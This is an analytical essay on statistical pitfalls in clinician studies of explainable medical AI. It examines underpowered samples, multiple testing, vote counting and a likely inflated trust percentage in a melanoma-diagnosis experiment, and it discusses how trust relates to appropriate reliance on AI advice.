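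Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With ten clinicians, an average change must reach about 0.72 standard deviations before p falls below 0.05. If the true change is 0.3, every significant study will overstate it more than twofold. Readers who see only the significant studies will greatly overestimate the effect, even if every researcher's calculations are correct.

In the recent paper *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, sixteen clinicians assessed five patients with a tool called AICare and five with an ordinary digital record. Nine used AICare first and seven used it second. They filled in the trust questionnaire only at the end, so the only statistical test of trust compares these two groups. The groups' average trust scores were 5.19 and 5.18 (p = .987).

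The two average trust scores happened to be close, but this does not show that order had no effect on trust. The standard deviations in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.86 to +0.88 points on a 7-point scale. Order could therefore have shifted trust by more than three-quarters of a point in either direction, and this study would have had little chance of detecting it.

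The same problem affects a more important result, the AICare paper's claim that the tool reduced workload "without compromising diagnostic accuracy". The accuracy test included eight clinicians at one hospital, who were right in 72.5% of cases with AICare and 62.5% without it (p = .619). If clinicians' scores with and without the tool had a correlation of 0.5, the confidence interval for the difference would run from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 32. These data cannot rule out a ten-point loss of accuracy, which would be serious. Senior clinicians improved by 24 points and junior ones got worse by 13, but with three juniors judging five patients per condition, a fall of 13 points means two fewer correct answers.

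To support a claim of no difference, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the true difference is smaller than the margin in both directions by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Unlike in the usual test, the null hypothesis is that an important difference exists, and researchers need evidence to reject it. A small, imprecise study therefore fails to establish equivalence, whereas under the usual test it would seem to support it.

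If the equivalence margin for AICare's order effect had been half a point, the study would not have established equivalence, because the 90% interval runs from about −0.70 to +0.72 and so extends beyond the margin in both directions. With the same standard deviations and no true difference, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would have required about 45 clinicians in each group. Choosing the margin is a judgement, and a researcher who sets it at two points can declare almost anything equivalent. When the outcome is accuracy, the margin should depend on how many extra missed diagnoses a hospital would tolerate in exchange for a lower workload.

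Larger samples of lay people are cheap to recruit. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed 318 participants for six conditions and recruited 320 online at $6.10 each for about 15 minutes, which comes to less than $2,000. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, sent invitations to hospitals across the United States and Canada, offered a raffle as compensation, and got 223 of the 256 physicians they planned for. Many studies of specialists will therefore remain small, but they can still report confidence intervals and avoid treating a large p-value as evidence of no effect.

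### An effect in one group and not in another

Gaube and colleagues' main result illustrates a related error. They divided the physicians in their experiment into 106 radiologists and 117 non-radiologists, who worked in internal or emergency medicine. All the advice was correct, so they counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. They therefore measured reliance only as how often physicians followed correct advice.

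With arrows, accuracy rose by 5.66 percentage points among non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.41 points among radiologists (p = .120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-radiologists "significantly benefited from the annotations", while the effect for radiologists was not significant. In their review, Rosenbacke and colleagues make the stronger claim that there was "no such benefit for radiologists".

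But radiologists did improve in the sample, by more than half as much as the others. To claim that arrows help one group more than the other, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains, called an interaction. They can do a rough version of this test with only the published numbers. A p-value of .042 corresponds to an effect about 2.03 times its standard error, and .120 to one about 1.55 times.

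| | Gain with arrows | Approximate standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 5.66 points | 2.8 | .042 |
| Radiologists | 3.41 points | 2.2 | .120 |
| Difference between the gains | 2.25 points | 3.5 | about .5 |

The standard error of the difference is larger than either of the others because it combines the uncertainty of both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 points, so the arrows might have helped non-radiologists much more than radiologists, or helped radiologists more.

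The paper's accuracy model tests for an interaction between arrows and the label on the advice (p = .139), but not between arrows and specialty. Half the physicians were told that the advice came from an AI and half that it came from a human radiologist. The headline result for all physicians together is that arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 (p = .002), but in a model of this kind, that figure applies to advice labelled as human. For advice labelled as AI, the estimate is 2.30 × 0.57, or about 1.3.

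Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed small effects, especially in comparing the two specialties, and that radiologists had little room to improve because most of them were right anyway. When accuracy starts that high, which gain is larger can depend on the scale. A rise from 80% to 85.7% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 90% to 93.4%, but it multiplies the odds of being right by slightly less (about 1.5, compared with nearly 1.6).

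In the AICare study, senior clinicians' confidence in their own assessments rose by an average of 0.22 points with the tool, a statistically significant increase (p = .035). Junior clinicians' confidence rose about three times as much, by 0.69 points, but that increase was not significant (p = .073). The difference in significance doesn't show that AICare makes only senior clinicians more confident.

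### Many tests

When an effect does not exist, a test for it still has a 5% chance of producing p < 0.05. With ten independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A study of explanations can easily reach ten tests by asking about trust, confidence, usefulness and workload, recording accuracy and time, and then splitting each result by experience. These outcomes usually correlate, which makes the exact figure hard to calculate, but the risk still grows with the number of tests.

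The most common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each would need p < 0.005. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

Gaube and colleagues report 12 p-values for the effects of explanatory arrows and of the AI label on three outcomes in two specialties. Three are below 0.05. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, the p-value of 0.042 for non-radiologists' accuracy would no longer be significant. The only result that would pass is that radiologists were more confident in their diagnosis when they thought the advice came from an AI, which is an effect of the label rather than the explanations.

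The results tables in the AICare paper contain 24 p-values, seven of them below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of these effects are probably real, but it is harder to know which. The researchers applied Holm's correction to follow-up comparisons between pairs, but they do not describe a correction across all outcomes and subgroups. If they had applied Holm's correction to all 24, the only result that would still be significant is that senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk chart more often than juniors did. That result compares nine people with three.

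Correcting for every test in a paper can be too strict, since it makes real effects in small studies even harder to detect. It is better to name one main outcome in advance, test it at 0.05, and present the rest as exploratory. Readers can check this only if the researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they saw the data. Without preregistration, a researcher who measured six attitudes and found a change only in trust can write the paper as if it had always been about trust. Wasserstein and Lazar say that reporting only the analyses that reach significance makes the p-values "essentially uninterpretable".

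Gaube and colleagues preregistered their experiment and calculated the sample they needed. Few other studies include such a calculation. Ud Din and colleagues identified only one among the 51 they reviewed that calculated power in advance. According to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), Peters and colleagues surveyed 220 user studies of explanations from 2012 to 2022 and found that most did not justify their sample size, yet most generalized their results beyond the sample. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most of 607 papers with user studies of explanations lacked reproducibility and a discussion of limitations.

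Some researchers justify their sample size by comparing it with those of other studies. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) reports a power calculation, but also notes that its 100 participants exceed the median of 20 at venues such as CHI, the conference where the AICare paper appeared. A sample larger than usual can still be too small for the question. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, lists more useful information, including the smallest effect the study could detect, the planned analyses, and how the researchers handled observations that are not independent.

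### Why counting significant studies misleads

When single studies are too small, researchers can look at many of them together, as Ud Din and colleagues did for medical imaging. In their review, 33 studies explicitly measured trust or confidence. The review classed the effect of explanations as positive in 24 of these studies (73%), mixed in seven, absent in one and negative in one.

Counting studies in this way, known as vote counting, can hide a real effect. Suppose explanations raise trust by half a standard deviation, and ten research groups each test this on ten clinicians. Each study has 29% power, so only about three will get a significant result. A reviewer who counts votes will conclude that explanations usually make no difference. Pooling the data from all 100 clinicians would almost certainly reveal the effect.

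Vote counting can also make an effect look larger than it is, because every study gets one vote regardless of size. Suppose a small study finds a rise of 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.3, and a large one finds 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.1. The vote is one for an effect and one against. A meta-analysis would weight each result by its precision, giving the large study nine times the weight of the small one and a combined estimate of 0.15 points. Ud Din and colleagues considered a meta-analysis but decided the studies differed too much in their tasks, explanations and measures. That decision is reasonable, but it means their count doesn't measure how much trust rose.

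The 24 positive results are not just chance. If explanations had no effect and studies were equally likely to lean either way, 24 positive results and one negative would almost never happen. A real effect may have produced them, but the review also describes other possible causes.

Twenty of the 51 studies asked clinicians to rate explanations without any comparison condition, which is the most serious limitation. In one of the largest, 97 surveyed clinicians gave heatmaps high ratings for trust. The largest study had 118 participants and compared three kinds of explanation. Some of its participants had no medical expertise, but the review includes them in its total of 861 clinicians.

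Rosenbacke and colleagues also had to decide which results counted as positive, and they acknowledge that other reviewers might classify borderline studies differently. For example, they may have based their verdict of "no effect" for Gaube and colleagues' experiment on the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which hardly changed. But the experiment also asked physicians how much they trusted the source of the advice, and averaged the answer with ratings of agreement, usefulness and willingness to consult the source again. When the advice came with arrows, this average rose by 0.25 points out of 7 for advice labelled as human (p = .001) and by about 0.18 for advice labelled as AI. Another reviewer might call that result positive, or mixed, because the rise was significant for non-radiologists but not for radiologists.

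## One claim examined: explanations and dermatologists' trust

A review that counts positive results has to accept most of them as reported, and the large melanoma experiment with dermatologists shows how much can depend on that. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, reported that clinicians' trust in an AI system rose by 17.52% when explanations accompanied its predictions (95% confidence interval 13.74% to 21.6%, P < 0.0001). *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* and a review, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, have since cited the rise in trust without giving its size.

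### What the clinicians did

The system classifies magnified photographs of skin lesions as melanomas, which are dangerous cancers, or nevi (moles). It detects features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The explanation names the features, outlines the part of the image each one is based on, and labels the evidence as strong or weaker. Two dermatologists helped design this display and preferred outlines to a coloured heatmap, which hid the lesion.

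The 116 clinicians who finished the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one nurse consultant. 109 of them judged the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: first without the AI, then with its prediction, and finally with its prediction and an explanation. The other seven came from a pilot study and joined in the second phase, so they never judged these images without the AI. For each image, the clinicians chose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)". In the second and third phases, they also rated their trust in each of the AI's decisions from 1 ("no trust") to 10 ("complete trust").

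This study's design is stronger than most in the field. It has a prediction-only condition and more than ten times as many clinicians as the median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, and the researchers preregistered their analysis and published their data. Its main weakness is that everyone saw the conditions in the same order, with the explanations last.

The averages below come from the article and from the 2023 preprint of the same title by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rows beneath it.

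| | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Nevi diagnosed as nevus | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
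| Trust in the AI's decision (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.96 |

### Where the 17.52% comes from

Average trust rose from 6.72 to 6.96, or about 3.6%, but the paper reports an increase about five times as large. It also reports a 12.25% rise in confidence, although confidence rose only from 7.52 to 7.78, or 3.5%.

Chanda and colleagues write that they compared the scores image by image, but they give no formula for the percentage. They most likely calculated a percentage change for each pair of ratings and then averaged those percentages, a method that exaggerates increases. Suppose one clinician's trust goes from 2 to 4 and another's goes from 8 to 6. The changes are +100% and −25%, which average to +37.5%, although the average rating is 5 both before and after.

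The distortion arises because a percentage change depends on the starting value. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rating can rise by as much as 900% but fall by at most 90%. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the average change is +25%, and it would still be +25% if the order of the two sessions were reversed. Ratings that merely fluctuate will therefore look like growing trust.

A few large swings would be enough to produce the published figure. Suppose four of 100 ratings rise from 1 to 5, four fall from 5 to 1, and the rest stay the same. The average rating doesn't change, but the average percentage change is +12.8%. Adding the real rise of about 3.6% brings the total close to 17.52%.

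The confidence interval fits this explanation too. If the researchers calculated it from 1,714 separate percentages, those percentages had a standard deviation of about 83 percentage points. That spread is very large for changes from a typical rating near 7, but some low ratings doubling or tripling could easily produce it.

Anyone can check this, because the public dataset, *HAM10000 expert-annotated explanations and pseudonymized reader study data*, contains every trust rating with an identifier for the clinician who gave it. The data can also be used to test for the distortion. The third and thirteenth images in each set were identical, so each clinician rated the same AI decision twice in a session without being told. If averaging the percentage changes between those two ratings also gives a clear increase, the averaging method is producing much of it.

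Even a correctly calculated percentage is a poor way to describe a change in ratings, because the scale's starting number is arbitrary. If the scale had run from 0 to 9, the same answers would have averaged 5.72 and 5.96, a rise of 4.2%. It is clearer to say that trust rose by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

### How certain the rise is

The t-test for trust used 1,714 pairs of ratings (116 clinicians times 15 images, minus 26 pairs that clinicians had flagged for poor image quality). It treated the pairs as independent, although a dermatologist probably responds to explanations similarly across most of her 15 images.

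The article doesn't report an intraclass correlation, so any correction needs an assumed value. Gaube and colleagues' data on X-ray advice gave about 0.3 for ratings by the same physician. At that value, with an average of 14.8 images per clinician, the design effect is about 5.1, which makes the margin of error about 2.3 times as wide. The interval for the percentage then runs from roughly 9% to 26%. Even with a correlation of 1, the highest possible, it would run from about 2% to 33% and still exclude zero.

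So the percentage remains positive under any assumption about the clinicians, but it is much less precise than the paper suggests. If it is an average of percentage changes, a positive value doesn't establish that trust rose, because fluctuations in the ratings alone would make that average positive.

The change in points is a better test, but its result is less secure. If the t-test compared the ratings themselves, P < 0.0001 means that the average rise was at least 3.9 times its standard error. The wider margin of error lowers that minimum to 1.7, and with 116 clinicians the ratio must be about 2 to reach p < 0.05. The rise would still be significant if the original ratio was well above 3.9, which it may have been. The correlation could also be lower than 0.3, because it depends here on how similar each clinician's changes are, and a clinician's general generosity cancels out of those.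 If the correlation is below about 0.2, the rise is significant even if the original ratio was only 3.9.

Averaging each clinician's change in trust from the published data, then testing the 116 averages, would settle this. The researchers analyzed accuracy and agreement with the AI this way, counting participants rather than images.

Neither reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* asked about the percentage or the unit of analysis. One, an expert in melanoma pathology, called the data analysis "well done". The other, an expert in machine learning, asked mostly about how the classifier worked and how it compared with others.

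### What the trust ratings followed

Even if the quarter-point rise in trust that came with explanations is real, trust varied much more depending on whether clinicians agreed with the AI. Across the two AI phases, they rated their trust at 7.55 on average when their diagnosis matched the AI's and at 4.80 when it didn't, a gap of 2.75 points, which is more than eleven times the rise with explanations.

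A dermatologist who has just answered "melanoma" when the AI predicted "nevus" has already rejected the AI's decision, so a low trust rating mostly repeats her diagnosis. Some of the rise in trust could therefore reflect more agreement. Agreement rose by 2.4 percentage points, and at 2.75 points of trust for each extra match, that alone would raise average trust by about 0.07 points, more than a quarter of the total rise. The figures can't show whether clinicians agreed because they trusted the AI more or gave higher trust ratings because they agreed.

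The article compares clinicians' trust by how certain the AI was, but not by whether its predictions were correct, which would be the obvious way to check whether trust was calibrated. In the third phase, the wording of the explanation showed the AI's certainty so that clinicians could judge when to trust a prediction and when to disregard it. Average trust was 6.95 for the 1,218 high-certainty predictions and 6.96 for the 496 low-certainty ones (P = 0.6). In the second phase, when clinicians had no information about certainty, the averages were 6.74 and 6.67.

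Showing the AI's certainty did not calibrate clinicians' trust, assuming that certainty was a useful guide to its accuracy. Showing it may have slightly affected their confidence in their own diagnoses, which was 7.82 for confident predictions and 7.69 for uncertain ones (P = 0.039).

When both the clinician and the AI diagnosed melanoma, clinicians tended to trust the AI more if its reasons overlapped with their own (correlation 0.23). When both diagnosed a nevus, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). To measure overlap, the researchers had clinicians pick the features behind each diagnosis from a list in the first phase, then compared these with the features the AI named later. The AI's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. The AI had learned to give this reason largely from one of the dermatologists who labelled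 the training images, and many participants disagreed with it.

The overall correlation across both diagnoses was only 0.087, so shared reasoning explains very little of the variation in trust. When an explanation does reassure a dermatologist by matching their reasoning, it will be just as reassuring if both contain the same mistake.

### Whether decisions improved

The AI's predictions alone raised clinicians' balanced accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). Of the 116 clinicians, 52 did better with explanations, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

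Doctors often remove a suspicious mole without being sure that it is a melanoma, so Chanda and colleagues also calculated a second set of scores that counted a melanoma as caught if the clinician chose to remove it, whatever the diagnosis. Clinicians would have removed 74.5% of the melanomas without AI, 90.3% with predictions, and 90.5% with explanations. They would have left 57.6% of the harmless moles in place without AI, 48.8% with predictions, and 46.0% with explanations. On these figures, explanations led clinicians to label more melanomas correctly, but hardly any more would have been removed, and slightly more patients would have had unnecessary surgery. The preprint gives no significance tests for these differences.

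The study's closest measure of reliance is agreement with the AI. Overall, agreement rose by 2.4 percentage points, a statistically significant increase (P = 0.009). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, but this increase was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9, P = 0.126).

The published averages can also be used to estimate how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was right. The AI classified 81% of the test images correctly. If it was also wrong on about 19% of the images the clinicians saw, their agreement with right advice rose from about 80% to 82% with explanations. On that assumption, clinicians were 17 percentage points more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice before they saw explanations, and 14 points more likely afterwards. They may have become slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, although the data are also compatible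 with no change or a slight improvement.

With 116 clinicians, the study was too small to show whether explanations increase agreement with wrong advice. Each clinician saw only about three images on which the AI was wrong, so changing one answer could move their score by 33 percentage points. If the true increase was 4.8 points, a study of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% power would take about 370 clinicians, or fewer if each saw more of the AI's mistakes. The results also don't rule out an increase of 10.9 points, the upper end of the interval, which would be a serious rise in over-reliance.

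Agreement is only a rough measure of reliance. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are better measures, and although the article does not report them, the researchers' public dataset has everything needed to calculate both with and without explanations. It includes the diagnoses that the 109 clinicians made alone in the first phase, the AI's predictions, and the correct answers.

### The researchers' own reading

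Chanda and colleagues state in a heading and in the introduction that the explanations did not make clinicians more accurate. They conclude that the effects of explanations "still need to be fully explored", and call for research on what happens when the AI is wrong. They also acknowledge that the conditions were artificial, that the system may perform differently on images from other clinics, and that they can't separate the effects of the text, the outlines and the certainty labels. They reported in the preprint's abstract that accuracy did not rise significantly, but left this out of the published article's abstract.

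Their conclusion about adoption goes further than their data. They argue that explanations can lead more clinicians to adopt AI because people "are more likely to follow the advice of a system they trust", and the abstract says the study highlights dermatologists' willingness to adopt such systems. But participants in the experiment could not choose whether to use the AI. The small rise in agreement is consistent with the argument, but if clinicians follow a system more because they trust it more, they will also follow its mistakes more.

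### The follow-up

Members of the same group returned to the question in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). They described the earlier findings on trust and confidence as "primarily based on subjective measures", which can be affected by biases and a wish to meet expectations. This time they tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists, using a webcam or a dedicated device, and did not ask about trust. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, first with predictions and then with explanations.

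Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Each dermatologist assessed 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 didn't change. As in the earlier study, explanations always came second, and the researchers accept that having seen the images before could have affected the answers.

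They suggest several reasons why accuracy rose significantly this time. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, without rating trust or confidence. The classifier was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its test images compared with 81%. The explanation was also simpler, showing only the feature the AI was most confident about. These reasons are all plausible, but both studies could have been measuring the same small effect. A rough test of the difference between the two gains, 2.8 points and 0.9 points, gives a p-value of about 0.2.

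Dermatologists could also become more accurate by following a better classifier more often. The 25 dermatologists who used the dedicated device made 400 diagnoses in each phase. With explanations, they agreed with the AI on 355 diagnoses, up from 342, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which corresponds to 336 and 345 correct answers. If every answer was either melanoma or nevus, they must have accepted right advice 11 more times and wrong advice two more times. Because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice each rose by roughly three or four percentage points. This is consistent with explanations making dermatologists follow the AI more without helping them spot its errors, but the evidence is weak because wrong advice was accepted in only two more cases.

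Eye-tracking shows that dermatologists looked before accepting the AI's answers. They fixated on more points when they disagreed with the AI, both without explanations (19.6 compared with 14.2) and with them (22.7 compared with 16.7). However, on images where the AI was wrong, there was no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations made dermatologists look more closely when they most needed to.

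In the German Cancer Research Center's announcement, *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, senior author Titus Brinker says the results show that explainable AI increases diagnostic confidence and can support endurance in difficult cases. The confidence ratings come from the earlier study, since the new one asked only for diagnoses. The evidence for endurance is weak. Without explanations, dermatologists' eyes fixed on slightly more points in difficult images than in easy ones (a correlation of 0.14), and with explanations this link disappeared (0.01). But when Chanda and colleagues analysed only the data from the more precise eye-tracking device, the correlation was 0.11 without explanations and 0.13 with them. The centre plans further studies of workload and diagnostic quality in real clinics.

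## Whether higher stated trust goes with better reliance

The idea that trust helps doctors use AI well can mean any of three things:

- Clinicians who report more trust rely on the AI more appropriately than clinicians who report less.
- A clinician reports more trust in cases where the AI is right than in cases where it is wrong.
- A change that raises average trust, such as adding explanations, also makes reliance more appropriate.

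To test these claims, researchers have to compare clinicians, cases and conditions, respectively, and the results can differ. Suppose three doctors each disagree with an AI on ten scans, and for each doctor, the AI is right on five and the doctor on the other five. The doctors rate their trust in each suggestion from 1 to 10.

| Doctor | Trust when the AI is right | Trust when it is wrong | Average trust | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers correct |
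|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

Trust seems harmful when we compare doctors, since the most trusting doctor makes the most mistakes, but it seems helpful when we compare cases, because all three doctors trust right advice more than wrong advice. If explanations raised every trust rating by one point but changed no decisions, comparing conditions with and without explanations would show higher trust and the same reliance.

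A correlation between trust and following advice across clinicians is not evidence that a hospital should add heatmaps to raise trust. C might follow more advice than A because she is less experienced, and a heatmap that raised A's trust ratings to C's level would not make A follow advice as often as C does.

### Scoring trust case by case

If clinicians rate their trust in every case, researchers can measure how well the ratings separate right advice from wrong. The usual score for this is the area under the curve (AUC). To calculate it for one doctor, they pair each case where the AI was right with each case where it was wrong, then check which case she trusted more:

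AUC = (pairs where right advice got the higher rating + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

For example, a doctor rates her trust in four right suggestions as 6, 5, 5 and 3, and in two wrong ones as 5 and 2. Of the eight pairs of one right and one wrong suggestion, the right one is rated higher in five, two are tied, and the wrong one is rated higher in one. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is (5 + 1) / 8 = 0.75. An AUC of 1 would mean she always trusted right advice more than wrong advice, and 0.5 is what she would get on average by rating at random. Below 0.5, she tends to trust the AI more when it is wrong.

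Adding a point to all her ratings would not change her AUC, so her AUC doesn't depend on how generously she rates. But this is only true if researchers calculate a separate AUC for each doctor. In the table above, A, B and C each have an AUC of 1. Pooling their ratings lowers the AUC to 0.78, because C trusts wrong advice more than A trusts right advice.

A high AUC can still be misleading. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no scans right on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She gives a high trust rating whenever the AI agrees with her and a low one whenever it doesn't. The AI agrees with her on 80% of the scans it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, so her AUC is 0.80. This matches her own accuracy, but she has not judged the AI's advice at all. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the AUC only for cases where her first answer differed from the AI's,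 on which she would score 0.5.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A doctor who rates all correct advice 9 and all wrong advice 8 has a perfect AUC, but she may still follow all of it. The AUC is also imprecise when the AI makes few errors. If a clinician sees three wrong suggestions, roughly the number in the melanoma experiment, the rating of just one can change that clinician's AUC by up to 0.33.

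### Do more trusting clinicians rely more appropriately?

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025) tested whether dermatologists' trust was related to their RAIR and RSR. The researchers showed 223 dermatologists images of 24 skin lesions. For each lesion, the dermatologist set a slider between 0 ("definitely benign") and 100 ("definitely malign"), saw where the AI placed the lesion on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and set it to be wrong on five lesions. It gave no explanations. In a questionnaire, participants rated their agreement with five statements about the system, such as "I believe in the system", on a 5-point scale.

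Dermatologists who reported more trust followed more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. For each extra point of trust, RAIR was about five percentage points higher and RSR about seven points lower. Both associations were statistically significant.

The associations were also weaker than the paper reports. It says trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% of the variation in RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The square roots of these smaller shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the researchers seem to have reported correlations as percentages of variation.

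The two effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. On average, each dermatologist had 6.2 lesions on which only the AI was right at first, and 2.6 on which only the dermatologist was. An extra point of trust therefore went with about 0.31 more wrong answers corrected and 0.18 more right answers changed to wrong ones, a net gain of about 0.13 correct answers out of 24.

There is still a good argument for raising trust here, even if that trust isn't well calibrated, because the AI was much more accurate than the dermatologists. When they were first wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 10% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, but it would have reached 79% if they had accepted every suggestion.

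Küper and colleagues conclude that participants could tell right advice from wrong, because their average weight of advice was higher when the AI was right. But the difference was small, as both averages round to 0.1. Their counts of changed answers show the opposite pattern, with dermatologists giving up a right answer after 14% of wrong suggestions and correcting a wrong answer after 10% of right ones.

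That comparison is slightly unfair to the dermatologists, because the study counted slider positions in the middle of the scale as wrong. If a lesion was malignant and a dermatologist moved from 65 to 58 after wrong advice, she counted as having abandoned the right answer, although she still thought the lesion was more likely malignant than not. A dermatologist who started at 35 for the same lesion would have had to move to 61 to count as having corrected a wrong answer.

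Dermatologists who were more confident in their first answers had a higher RSR, but not a significantly lower RAIR. This suggests that confidence helped them resist wrong advice without making them reject right advice. However, part of the link between confidence and RSR comes from the scoring. The researchers inferred confidence from the slider, counting positions near either end as confident, and someone who starts at 95 has to move much further to lose a right answer than someone who starts at 65.

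More experienced dermatologists reported less trust and followed less of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect, but they were not significantly more accurate than their colleagues before or after seeing its suggestions. The simplest reading is that trust reflected a general willingness to follow the AI rather than an ability to tell when it was right. Following the advice could also have raised trust, since participants rated the system after using it. A dermatologist who had just accepted several suggestions might have rated it highly to be consistent.

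Intensive care doctors' opinions of an AI were less closely related to what they did. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 of these doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and an explanation listing the most important inputs.

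Compared with the doses doctors chose without advice, the AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour when it came without an explanation and 85 ml per hour when it came with one. Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how close their doses were to the AI's. A more positive attitude to AI before the experiment correlated only very weakly with prescribing closer to its recommendations (about 0.08 for fluid and 0.07 for the vasopressor), and neither correlation was significant.

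Even those p-values are probably too low. A correlation of 0.078 with p = 0.075 implies about 520 observations, so the analysis seems to have treated each prescription as a separate observation. If each of the 86 doctors counted as one observation, the same correlation would have a p-value of nearly 0.5.

Nagendran and colleagues go a little too far in saying that their results cast doubt on self-reports as a way to evaluate explanations. An explanation can be useful because it reveals a poor recommendation, and a doctor who rates it highly for that reason will move away from the AI's dose. A doctor whose dose matches the AI's might have chosen it anyway. Sepsis treatment also has no agreed correct dose, so the study could measure the AI's influence but not whether following it was appropriate.

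In the ultrasound study, by contrast, clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to have a larger fall in error when the explanations were shown (r = −0.74, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that participants knew whether the explanations helped them. This result is stronger than a correlation between clinicians' ratings and their agreement with the model would be, because the outcome was accuracy.

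But with ten clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to −0.9. The researchers also tested many other characteristics, including age, experience and earlier opinions of AI, which makes a chance finding more likely. Nothing they knew before the final stage predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use the result to decide in advance which clinicians should see explanations.

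### Is trust higher when the AI is right?

Few studies directly test whether higher stated trust goes with better reliance, even when they collect the ratings needed to do so. The breast cancer experiment collected trust ratings for each case and produced at least two papers, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) and the later *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Both report the same average participant age, the same mix of professions and several identical statistical estimates, so they almost certainly describe the same clinicians and should not count as two independent results. Neither paper compares trust in correct and incorrect AI suggestions.

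The 2024 paper reports a correlation of 0.85 between trust and agreement. The later paper describes the two scales as having the same labels, but the screen pictured in the 2024 paper shows different ones. Either way, the questions "How much do you agree with the AI suggestion?" and "How much do you trust the AI suggestion?" appeared together. Clinicians who answered both similarly might have had an AUC well above 0.5 just because they could read ultrasound images.

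In the later paper, trust was about 0.27 points higher when the AI's confidence was at least 90% than when it was lower. The dermatologists in the melanoma study made no such distinction. Whether the 0.27-point difference reflects good calibration depends on how much more often the AI was right when its confidence was high. Difficult images could also have lowered the AI's confidence and made clinicians less inclined to agree with it, whether or not they paid attention to the percentage.

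According to the abstract, high confidence scores "substantially increased trust" and led to over-reliance. But trust was only 0.10 points higher for images with high scores than for images with no score, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.169). The evidence for over-reliance is also weak. The results table lists a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points for high-confidence images (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low-confidence images (p = 0.675).

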